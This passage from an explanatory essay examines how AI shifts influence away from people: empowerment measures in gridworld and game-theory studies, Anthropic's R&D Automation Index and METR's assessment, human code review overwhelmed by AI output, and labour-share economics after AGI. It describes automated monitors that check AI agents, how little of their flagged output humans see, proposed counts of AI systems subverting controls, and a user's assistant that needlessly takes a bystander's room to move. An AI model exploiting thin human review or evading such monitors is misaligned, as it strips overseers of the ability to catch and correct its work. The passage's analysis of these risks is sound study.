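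The user earned significantly less reward with the joint assistant than with one that looked after the user alone. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with one acting at random, so the user there lost only part of the benefit of useful help. Someone who had bought the assistant might still object, and would have reason to prefer a product that ignored bystanders. Yang and colleagues suggest that the joint assistant may fit society's wider values better despite the user's loss, but they leave open whose interests an assistant should serve.

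Maximizing the sum of people's empowerment doesn't protect every individual. If one plan gives the user and a bystander 1 bit each, and another gives the user 2 bits and the bystander 0.5, the second has the higher total. The method also becomes harder to use as the number of bystanders grows, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do. A rule against reducing anyone's empowerment below a reference level would protect the bystander more directly, though it might leave the assistant with little it could do in a crowded place.

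### An absolute loss from someone else's gain

The bystander loses absolute capability, because with the hallway blocked, their own moves have less effect on where they end up. This would be true even if the user disappeared. The loss differs from a job applicant's because nobody compares the bystander with the user.

Yet the bystander's loss happens because somebody else gains. In the first grid, both people can reach the goal and enjoy it in full, and the only scarce thing is room to move in the hallway. That scarcity doesn't explain the whole loss, since moving aside would have freed the user equally well, so the assistant took something from the bystander that the user didn't need. Elsewhere the conflict may be real, as the user's loss under the joint assistant suggests, although some of that loss could also reflect how the assistant learned. A falling share is therefore a poor guide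 to what went wrong, because it would look much the same if the assistant had freed the user and left the hallway open.

A fall in bits could still be harmless if the bystander didn't care about what they lost. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure based on goals. For each goal a person might have, the measure takes the chance that they would achieve it if they tried, and combines these chances into one score. If every goal is either certain or impossible, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of achievable goals. Someone who can achieve four goals scores 2, and losing two of them reduces the score to 1.

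The two measures can give very different results. A panel that lets a person choose among 1,024 patterns of coloured light gives 10 bits of empowerment, while one that opens either of two doors gives only 1 bit but is far more useful to a person who wants to leave the room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer the first kind of panel. They also show that information alone can't distinguish a working panel from one with its controls swapped. If the button for each door opens the other one, the result still reveals which button the person pressed, but someone who doesn't know about the swap never gets the door they want.

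Their main theorem does show, roughly, that a person with very low empowerment, whose actions can convey very little information, can't reliably achieve many goals that have different outcomes. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can, so a large fall in bits is better evidence of a loss than a large rise is of a gain. The theorem uses a fuller measure than the rough estimate in the grids, so it doesn't apply to them exactly. But Yang and colleagues also found that the bystander earned less reward, which means it reached its goal less often, and that is a loss by its own standards.

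### When everyone is capable

In the grids, only the user has an assistant. If other people or AI systems also become more capable, their actions may interfere with one another. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat everyone else's actions as noise that obscures the effect of an agent's own. In the simplest case, with one dimension and some standard assumptions about the noise, their formula reduces to

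empowerment = ½ × log₂(1 + own effect ÷ (background noise + interference from others))

In an invented example, the background noise is 1, and AI doubles the strength of a person's effect on their surroundings while raising everyone else's combined effect tenfold.

| | Own effect | Interference | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, others out of the way | 3 | 0 | 1.00 bits |
| After, others out of the way | 6 | 0 | 1.40 bits |
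| Before, others in the way | 3 | 2 | 0.50 bits |
| After, others in the way | 6 | 20 | 0.18 bits |

Doubling this person's strength gives them more control if other people's actions don't reach them, and their smaller share of influence doesn't matter. If those actions do reach them, the same doubling leaves them with about a third of the control they had, so a person can have a larger effect on the world but less control over their own part of it.

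Shah and colleagues simulated agents that each tried to increase their own empowerment. When a tendon joined two agents, one came to dominate the other if their strengths were unequal, but they cooperated if their strengths were similar. A flock of 125 agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions, whereas members of such a simulated flock usually end up moving the same way. These are simple mechanical systems, so they are weak evidence of how people with AI assistants would behave. They do suggest that giving the bystander an assistant of similar strength might remove the imbalance that allows one side to dominate, as well as reopening a hallway.

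*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) gives a game theory result for the case where interests are strictly opposed. It defines POWER as a person's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The calculation holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, finds the best result the person could get for each goal they might have, and averages these results.

Their theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if others lose. The sum of the players' POWER is at least that total. The two are equal only when every player is already making the best possible response to the others, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

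A player's POWER is what they could expect to get by playing their best response, so it can't be lower than what they actually expect to get. The players' expected payoffs add up to the fixed total, so their POWER adds up to at least that much. If any player is making a mistake, the sum is higher, because that player could do better by correcting it and the others could do better by exploiting it.

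For example, in a guessing game with coins, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 point if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ, so their points always total 1.

| How they play | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First always shows heads, second plays at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both play at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

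In the first row, either player could guarantee a win by responding correctly to the other, although they couldn't both win at once. When the second player starts playing at random, that player's POWER stays at 1, but the first player's falls to 0.5 because the second player is no longer predictable. Similarly, either of two beginners at chess could beat the other with perfect play. As midco and TurnTrout put it, improving your own play takes POWER from your opponents without adding to yours.

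An AI adviser that helped everyone play better would thus use up this slack, until the players' POWER added up to no more than the fixed total. From then on, if a shift between equilibria gave one player more POWER, the others would have less in total, and any player whose share fell would also lose POWER in absolute terms. But this holds only while the total stays fixed, and one commenter pointed out that in ordinary life new ideas often create options that nobody had before.

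Daniel Kokotajlo, who also commented on the post, found it odd that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly. He proposed counting "useful power" instead, meaning a player's share of the total. Turner objected that using shares would make power look fixed even when it isn't. Their disagreement is an example of the wider one about absolute and relative power. Kokotajlo's measure would show that nobody gains an advantage when everyone gets worse at chess, but it would leave out the opportunities their mistakes create.

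When interests are not strictly opposed, the theorem doesn't apply. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that players with identical goals could all have as much POWER as possible at the same time, and they conjectured that gains tend to come at others' expense in games more generally. They had proved only the constant-sum case. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, looks for a score that places other games between the two extremes. One candidate is

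alignment = highest total reward possible − sum of the best rewards each player could get separately

The score is 0 if everyone can get their best outcome at the same time and negative if they can't. In the follow-up's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 4 in total, but each could get 3 by betraying a partner who cooperates, so the score is 4 − (3 + 3) = −2. The follow-up doesn't claim this is the right measure, and it leaves open how the score relates to POWER.

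In a grid where both people can reach the goal and each earns 1 for reaching it, the score is 2 − 2 = 0, which means the user's and the bystander's interests are fully aligned by this measure. The bystander still loses because the assistant acts only for the user.

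## Staff at an AI company whose models lead more of the work

An AI assistant can also take influence away from the person it works for by doing more of that person's job. Staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, are in this position because they use Claude to develop its successors. Their influence is compared here with that of the AI systems themselves, and Anthropic has tried to measure how much of the work those systems do.

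### When Claude "leads"

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research and development tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The definitions and percentages below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, except the AL3 figure, which is calculated by subtraction.

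| Level | Who does what | Part of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People work alone or with more limited help from AI | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | at least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution | none |

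In February 2026, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

Anthropic built the index from a sample of about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude rater chose the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A rater that overestimated Claude's part would inflate the index. Written records may also miss some of the thinking and talking that people do to steer a project.

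The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how quickly people's share of the work shrank. If Claude's share of every task grew from 65% to 75%, and the rater took "most of a task" to mean 70%, the index would jump from 0% to 100%, although people would have given up only a tenth of the work. This is a reason to be wary of extending the trend. Benjamin Todd extends it in a forecast, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

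Claude's share of the code is much larger than 26%. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports this figure. Both numbers can be true because a person can direct a task closely and still have Claude write all the code.

### How much faster the company moves

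Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a higher estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

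Part of the disagreement is about timing, since METR's data included newer models that Anthropic had not released. But METR also thought that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

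Staff reported much larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions divided the possible answers.

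Even accurate answers wouldn't imply that the whole company moved 12 times faster. The Next Web describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic and connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (part left at the old speed + part made faster ÷ its speed-up)

If half the work of developing a model stays at the old speed and the other half goes 12 times faster, development overall goes about 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12)). The split is invented, but it shows how a large personal gain could fit with METR's estimate for the company.

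The formula also implies that once AI does half the work very quickly, the pace depends almost entirely on the people doing the other half. Their influence over the pace can therefore grow while their share of output falls. A company that wants to move faster also has a strong reason to take the slow part of the work away from them.

### Ten months under a target to double output

Anthropic has not described what happened to its reviewers in as much detail as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does for a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.

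He and colleagues had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and logs of who used AI coding tools and when. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This difference-in-differences design is meant to remove changes that would have happened anyway.

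Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% carried a label attributing them to AI, up from almost none at the start of the study. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

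It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. The main estimate is a gain of 46% at the level of use in April 2026, after controlling for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who hadn't yet started give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, and the firm put no limit on their use, so a typical firm would probably gain less.

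Review changed as follows.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Combining the percentages with the growth in volume gives rough totals. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they did more substantive reviewing in absolute terms, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

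He and his colleagues found no sign that the code got worse. The firm reversed a slightly smaller proportion of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are coarse tests, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and a design that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

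The extra code may also have achieved less than its volume suggests. He and colleagues see their checks as evidence that developers weren't gaming the target, but say that none of the checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. A developer's output could therefore grow faster than their effect on what people use. For the same reason, AI's share of code is a poor measure of its share of influence.

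### Who decides, and who can say no

People's share of output is the fraction of the code, text or analysis that they produce themselves. Their share of decisions is the fraction of choices they make, such as which problem to work on, which design to use and whether to accept a result. People can have a small share of output and a large share of decisions, like an architect who decides where every wall of a house goes but lays none of the bricks.

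A researcher who asks Claude for ten possible experiments and picks one has made a decision, but Claude decided which ten to offer. Claude may also settle hundreds of details within the chosen experiment that the researcher never sees. The R&D Automation Index doesn't measure the number or importance of these choices. At AL4, a person still writes the prompt and supervises, so 26% is not the proportion of Anthropic's decisions that Claude makes. The true proportion could be lower if people keep the choices that matter most, or higher if the details turn out to matter more than expected. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI can't yet make the most important contributions to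 model training on its own.

The power to stop or redirect the work differs in that someone can hold it without using it. A night watchman who never presses the alarm still has power if the alarm works. At Anthropic, software does most of the routine stopping. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

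People therefore saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts through this channel. They also supervise agents during their own work, so the 50 cases are only part of the scrutiny that agents receive. The figures also can't show whether a low number means that agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the automated reviewers miss much of what agents do.

Managers may find it hard to order a stop even when the agents would obey. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads the industry. Its chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, in the same months that METR was finding that the company had sped up. Competition with other companies makes stopping hard whether people or AI write the code, so the speed-up doesn't mean that Claude had taken control of the decision.

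### Ten times as many approvals

A reviewer can gain formal authority, in that more changes await her approval, while giving each one less attention. In an invented example, one change in ten has a serious fault. A reviewer handles 20 changes a week, takes 30 minutes over each, and catches 80% of the faults. AI then raises the number of changes to 200 a week, and she increases her total reviewing time by half. She now has only a few minutes for each change and catches 20% of the faults.

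| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that need her approval each week | 20 | 200 |
| Time she spends reviewing | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| Time per change | 30 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Changes with a serious fault | 2 | 20 |
| Faulty changes she stops | 1.6 | 4 |
| Faulty changes she approves | 0.4 | 16 |

She now decides on ten times as many changes as before and stops more than twice as many faulty ones. She has gained power by an absolute measure of what she brings about. But she now lets most faulty changes through, whereas she used to stop most of them. Even if AI made faults half as common, she would approve eight faulty changes a week, 20 times as many as at the start.

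She could do better by dividing her time unequally. If she knew which 20 changes mattered most, she could scrutinise them as well as before, giving each the old 30 minutes, and still have 100 seconds for each of the rest. But sorting 200 changes takes time too, so she would probably use an AI tool to do it. Her authority would then depend on whether the tool could identify important changes, and she would have little chance of noticing any it ranked too low.

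### Delegation or nominal approval

On one reading, staff who pass work to AI are like managers who gain capable subordinates. They can try more ideas and see more of them finished, and they lose nothing they need by doing a smaller share of the typing. Evidence from the software firm gives this reading some support. Its developers completed more features, and its managers, many of whom had shipped little code before, had the largest proportional gains. The firm reversed no larger a proportion of changes than before, as one would expect if reviewers had dropped only the least important checks.

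On the other reading, people keep approving work after they stop examining it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October 2026 survey, found that most respondents had more code to review because of AI, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links the extra burden to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Developers in the second survey who used AI to help with review found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

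Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed changes with traceable AI involvement less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have accounted for it. Among "fleet operators" (people who run many agents), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines also fell for every kind of change, including those with no detectable AI involvement, so AI authorship alone can't explain the whole decline.

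Both readings can be true of the same firm. Developers who direct AI can do more than before, but approval has become more of a formality for many of the changes they produce. Because AI writes these changes, the developers may not have read them closely, and a second person who approves them without examining them no longer guards against that.

Over time, staff who delegate work to AI can also end up approving it in name only. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who relied on AI for long periods became worse at evaluating and debugging code. A manager who has forgotten how to do a subordinate's job can still refuse to approve the work, but is less able to tell when to refuse. Staff in that position would have lost an ability they had before AI, as well as some of their share of influence.

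### Measurements that would tell them apart

A low rejection rate can mean that the work is good or that reviewers don't read it. A company could tell which by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also compare the time they spend on each change with its importance, and ask them a few days later what the change does and why they approved it. If reviewers kept catching the same share of serious faults as the number of changes grew, the staff would be delegating successfully. If that share fell towards zero, their approval would provide almost no check on the work.

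The power to redirect work needs a separate test. Managers could order a group of agents to abandon a plan halfway through, time how long the work takes to stop, and see whether staff can continue it without the agents. They could also count how often people change a project's goal rather than its details. If staff correct many small errors but never change a plan, they may have kept only the less important decisions.

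*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes wider measures for companies that develop AI. These include how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert the controls on them, and how much research spending goes to capital rather than people. The last is a company-level counterpart of labour's falling share of national income. Researchers who spent their time choosing directions and checking results would fit the first reading better than those who spent it clearing a queue of approvals. Spending is easier to measure but is weaker evidence about control. The software firm's monthly bill for its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in less than a year, which could mean that developers were able to do more or that they depended more on the tool.

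Anthropic's figures for the index, its code and its monitoring are all self-reported. The company says it plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor key metrics such as these. METR's assessment went further than a company's own report, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended this, saying the details could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. Planted-fault tests would be easier to publish, because the share of faults caught reveals little about how to train a model.

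## Workers whose wages hold while labour's share falls

AI could shrink people's role in production throughout the economy. Economists usually measure that role by the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages. The capital share goes to the owners of buildings, machines, land and companies. A worker's pay can therefore hold steady while her share of national income falls.

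The labour share has so far stayed near the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues reported for the United States. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Philip Trammell of Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it had been there for hundreds of years. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives a past range of 20% to 40% for the capital share in developed countries, which would put today's labour share near the bottom of its own range. Some economists think the labour share has fallen over the last few decades, but Imas cited research in which the fall disappears if the accounting rules stay the same throughout. Those rules determine, for example, how much of a self-employed plumber's income counts as wages, since it pays for both his work and his van.

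Trammell's explanation for the stability is that nobody has yet automated any product completely. Even when a machine does the last step, people helped build it and supply its parts. Capital receives a steady share of about 50% of the value of American computers and electronics over the whole supply chain. AI could change this by allowing some goods to reach buyers without paid human work at any stage.

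### Paying workers what it would cost to replace them

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of paid work. In his model, people and computing power ("compute") can each do any task:

work done = human work + compute used ÷ compute that replaces one unit of human work

If replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 5 units of compute, 100 units will do 20 hours of it.

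Restrepo assumes that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that total compute keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as the ability to replace any human work with some finite amount of compute, though that amount may be so large that replacing people isn't worthwhile. He includes physical work by letting "compute" stand for energy as well as calculation. He also includes therapy and medicine, because he thinks a good enough AI doctor would make up for not being human.

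Restrepo then separates essential, or "bottleneck", work from inessential, or "supplementary", work. Output can't grow for ever unless each kind of essential work also grows for ever, or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples of essential work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Inessential work can stay at the same level without holding up growth or becoming enormously expensive. Here he suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and possibly academic economics.

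In the long run, computers do at least some of every kind of essential work. If only people produced energy, for example, it would become scarcer relative to other things, because computers would do more of everything else each year while the number of people stayed the same. The price of energy would rise until it was worth using compute to produce it. People might still do essential work alongside computers, and they might remain the only ones doing some inessential jobs.

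This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which many people take to mean that two trading partners should each specialise in what they do relatively well. Restrepo replies that when one partner is much larger, it produces both goods and sets their relative prices. Here the larger partner is the AI economy, so the cost of doing a job with compute determines what a person can charge for doing it:

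wage = output from one unit of compute × compute that replaces the worker

Suppose replacing a nurse for an hour takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could produce $3 worth of goods elsewhere. Her hour of work then saves $30 of compute. If she asked for $31, the hospital would use a computer instead, and if it paid her $29, another employer could gain by offering her more. So her wage settles at $30, although a computer could do everything she does. Workers who can do several tasks move to the one that takes the most compute to replicate, because it pays best. Where only people do an inessential job, their wage must be below the cost of replacing them, since employers would otherwise automate it.

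If all work is essential, total income comes to

total income = output from one unit of compute × (total compute + human work measured in compute)

This formula adds human work to compute. Before AGI, by contrast, output depends on combining the two, so each makes the other more valuable. Labour's share follows directly:

labour share = human work measured in compute ÷ (total compute + human work measured in compute)

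In a hypothetical economy, each unit of compute produces one unit of income, and the whole workforce is worth 60 units of compute.

| Total compute | Total wages | Total income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 940 | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 9,940 | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |

Workers can buy just as much in the last row as in the first. Their share falls because compute has grown and they haven't. (All three rows describe an economy that already has AGI, so the first only happens to resemble today's.)

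In a second version of the model, AI also does research that makes both compute and human work more productive, so wages rise with technology. If discoveries doubled the output of every unit in the last row, workers would earn 120, but total income would be 20,000 and labour's share would still be 0.6%.

Labour's share could take a long time to fall even after AGI arrives. Restrepo compares human brains with the world's computers, which could perform about 10²¹ operations per second in early 2023, by one estimate. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the low end of his range, eight billion people have about 8,000 times the computers' capacity. At the high end, 10¹⁸, they have about 8 million times as much. He also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the capacity of all human brains negligible by comparison. But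 a brain's capacity may be a poor guide to the compute needed to replace a worker, since tasks such as adding up invoices don't require a whole brain's worth of calculation.

### Whose wages would hold

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, and he proves this by imagining a zone where nobody uses AI. If 1% of workers moved there and worked in the old way, they would produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce. A competitive economy puts workers where they add the most to output, so these workers add at least as much in their present jobs as they would in the zone, and their wages reflect what they add.

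The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Farmers in the zone would also need land, and AI firms might outbid them for it. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, which could leave workers who own no land worse off. In a review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that labour's share would fall but that wages might rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

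Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is more pessimistic about wages. In *Post-AGI Economics as if Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), he argues that the price of human labour could drop to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage without contradicting comparative advantage, because starting another copy of an AI system may cost very little. But in Restrepo's model, cheap AI alone can't cut every worker's wage like this. If every task took a ten-thousandth as much compute, each unit of compute would produce 10,000 times as much, and wages would stay the same. For wages to collapse, something else would have to be scarce, or the compute needed would have to fall much more for some workers' tasks than for others.

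Kulveit's other objection is harder to answer within the model. Employing a person has costs beyond her wage, especially if machines that work far faster do the rest of the process. If those costs exceed the value of her work, nobody will hire her at any wage. He compares this with five-year-olds, who are not employable in a modern economy.

Some workers may lose even when total wages hold. A skill that computers can't yet replicate may be scarce enough to command a high wage. Once AI can do the last task that depends on it, the wage falls to the cost of the compute. Restrepo expects wages to drop suddenly if compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, because employers will automate each task as soon as they can. If compute is scarce, he expects them to automate more gradually. Imas mentioned telephone operators, whose work took 20 years to automate after the technology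 existed. The operators found other jobs, but at lower pay.

### When the share would stop falling

Accumulating capital can reduce its owners' share of income. Trammell and Patel give the example of a desert where a few people own all the oases. If they dig many more, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total than before. Hammers similarly lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. Capital and labour are gross complements when accumulating capital lowers the capital share, as in these cases, and gross substitutes when it raises that share.

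Economists tell the two cases apart with a number called the elasticity of substitution:

elasticity = percentage change in capital per worker ÷ percentage change in the cost of labour relative to capital

If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when it is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. The next table, calculated with a standard formula, shows what happens when an economy doubles its capital but keeps the same number of workers.

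| | Before | After, elasticity 2 | After, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 136 | 125 |
| Income per unit of capital (before = 1) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Capital income | 40 | 66 | 31 |
| Wages | 60 | 70 | 94 |
| Labour share | 60% | 51% | 75% |

Wages rise in both cases, but they rise much more when capital still needs people to use it.

Trammell and Patel believe that capital and labour have been gross complements until now. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that American firms can't easily substitute capital for labour. This would explain why labour's share has stayed roughly constant despite so much investment. They expect advanced AI and robots to turn capital and labour into gross substitutes, because robots that need no human operators stay useful as they multiply. In their view, the capital share would then rise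 to 100%, so people's incomes would depend on how much capital they owned.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but doubts that it will reach 100%. He thinks that could happen in only two ways. Either capital and labour become perfect substitutes, which he says would make labour worthless, or capital grows without limit. For capital to keep growing, investors must always find that

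return on an extra machine > depreciation + return that savers require for waiting

Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, and that savers might require a 3% return. For capital to keep growing, an extra machine would then have to earn more than 33% a year, however many machines there already were. If the return fell below that, capital would stop growing, and its share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

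In Restrepo's model, workers are still worth paying even though computers can replace them at every task, because compute is scarce. With only 40 units of compute, labour receives 60% of income. Both of Albrecht's routes therefore depend on whether capital keeps growing, which Restrepo assumes rather than proves.

Albrecht's 33% hurdle is a good reason to question that assumption, although obsolescence may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Hardware becomes obsolete because the same money now buys something better, so an owner who spends the same amount each year on replacing it can end up with more and more compute. But owners can't live on the money they spend on replacements, so a capital share of 90% would overstate how much they could consume.

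Labour would also keep a positive share if computers could never do some essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a physical task of this kind. Its title refers to the observation that many everyday physical skills are harder to automate than abstract reasoning. The paper combines the two kinds of work in the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard one in economics:

total income = technology × (cognitive work)^(1 − β) × (physical work)^β

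If only people can do the physical work and computers do everything else, labour's share tends to β. With β at 0.2, workers would receive 20% of income however much compute there was, and wages would grow with the economy. The share is constant because this formula implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the two kinds of work. With a lower elasticity, labour's share would keep rising as compute grew, and with a higher one it would still tend to zero.

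*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the essential human task will be checking what AI does. Without enough human verification, AI agents would produce work that looks valuable but damages the economy, so the economy would still need people. Restrepo assumes that compute can replace all work, including checking, so the two papers disagree about what AI will be able to do. Employers will evidently try to automate verification too, as the software firm that He and colleagues studied did with code review. People will keep the task only if AI remains too unreliable to do it.

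### What people buy when machines are cheap

Even if computers can do everything, people may spend a smaller share of their income on what AI produces, because spending is price times quantity. Suppose people spend 40 on automated goods, and the price then falls by 99%. They would spend 20 if they bought 50 times as much, and 200 if they bought 500 times as much.

In the June interview, Trammell said that either outcome was possible. People might get enough of automated goods so quickly that they would spend most of their money on things they want a person to do. Computing is a precedent. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to research by Chad Jones that Patel mentioned.

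Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. He thinks doctors are a better example than ballet. Software could do most of a doctor's tasks, and patients might still pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. In an experiment he described, people were willing to pay much more for a unique art print if a human had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human's print fell a lot and the price of the AI's print stayed the same. Buyers seemed to value the connection with one particular artist. An experiment on art prints is weak evidence about a whole economy, and Imas stressed that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational or how much people would pay to keep a human in them.

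New products are the main reason to expect AI's share to grow. Trammell imagined that a Mongolian of the distant past might have expected automation to give people all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they could want, and people to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singing still accounts for a negligible part of spending. Trammell expects AI to bring a similar variety of new products. Patel noted that the H100, an AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though there is newer technology and the world has far more compute. For now, people are finding uses for compute as fast as firms can supply it.

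### When nobody needs to end a strike

A steady wage does not show what would happen if workers refused to work. The first column below describes an economy that can produce nothing without labour, and the second describes the economy in the last row of the earlier table.

| | Labour is essential | Compute can replace all labour |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 9,940 |
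| Total income if all workers stop | 0 | 9,940 |
| What owners lose | 40 | 0 |

In the first economy, the owners lose all their income during a general strike, so they would gain by giving up some of their 40 to end it. In the second, the strikers lose their 60 and the owners lose nothing. Real owners might need time to reassign their machines, so a sudden strike could still hurt them for a while. But workers would have lost the ability to stop production, even though their pay was the same.

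Restrepo describes this as a loss of meaning. Today the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working, but in his model "we would not be missed". The writer Rudolf Laine and the computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, think the loss would be much more practical, since institutions treat people well largely because they need them.

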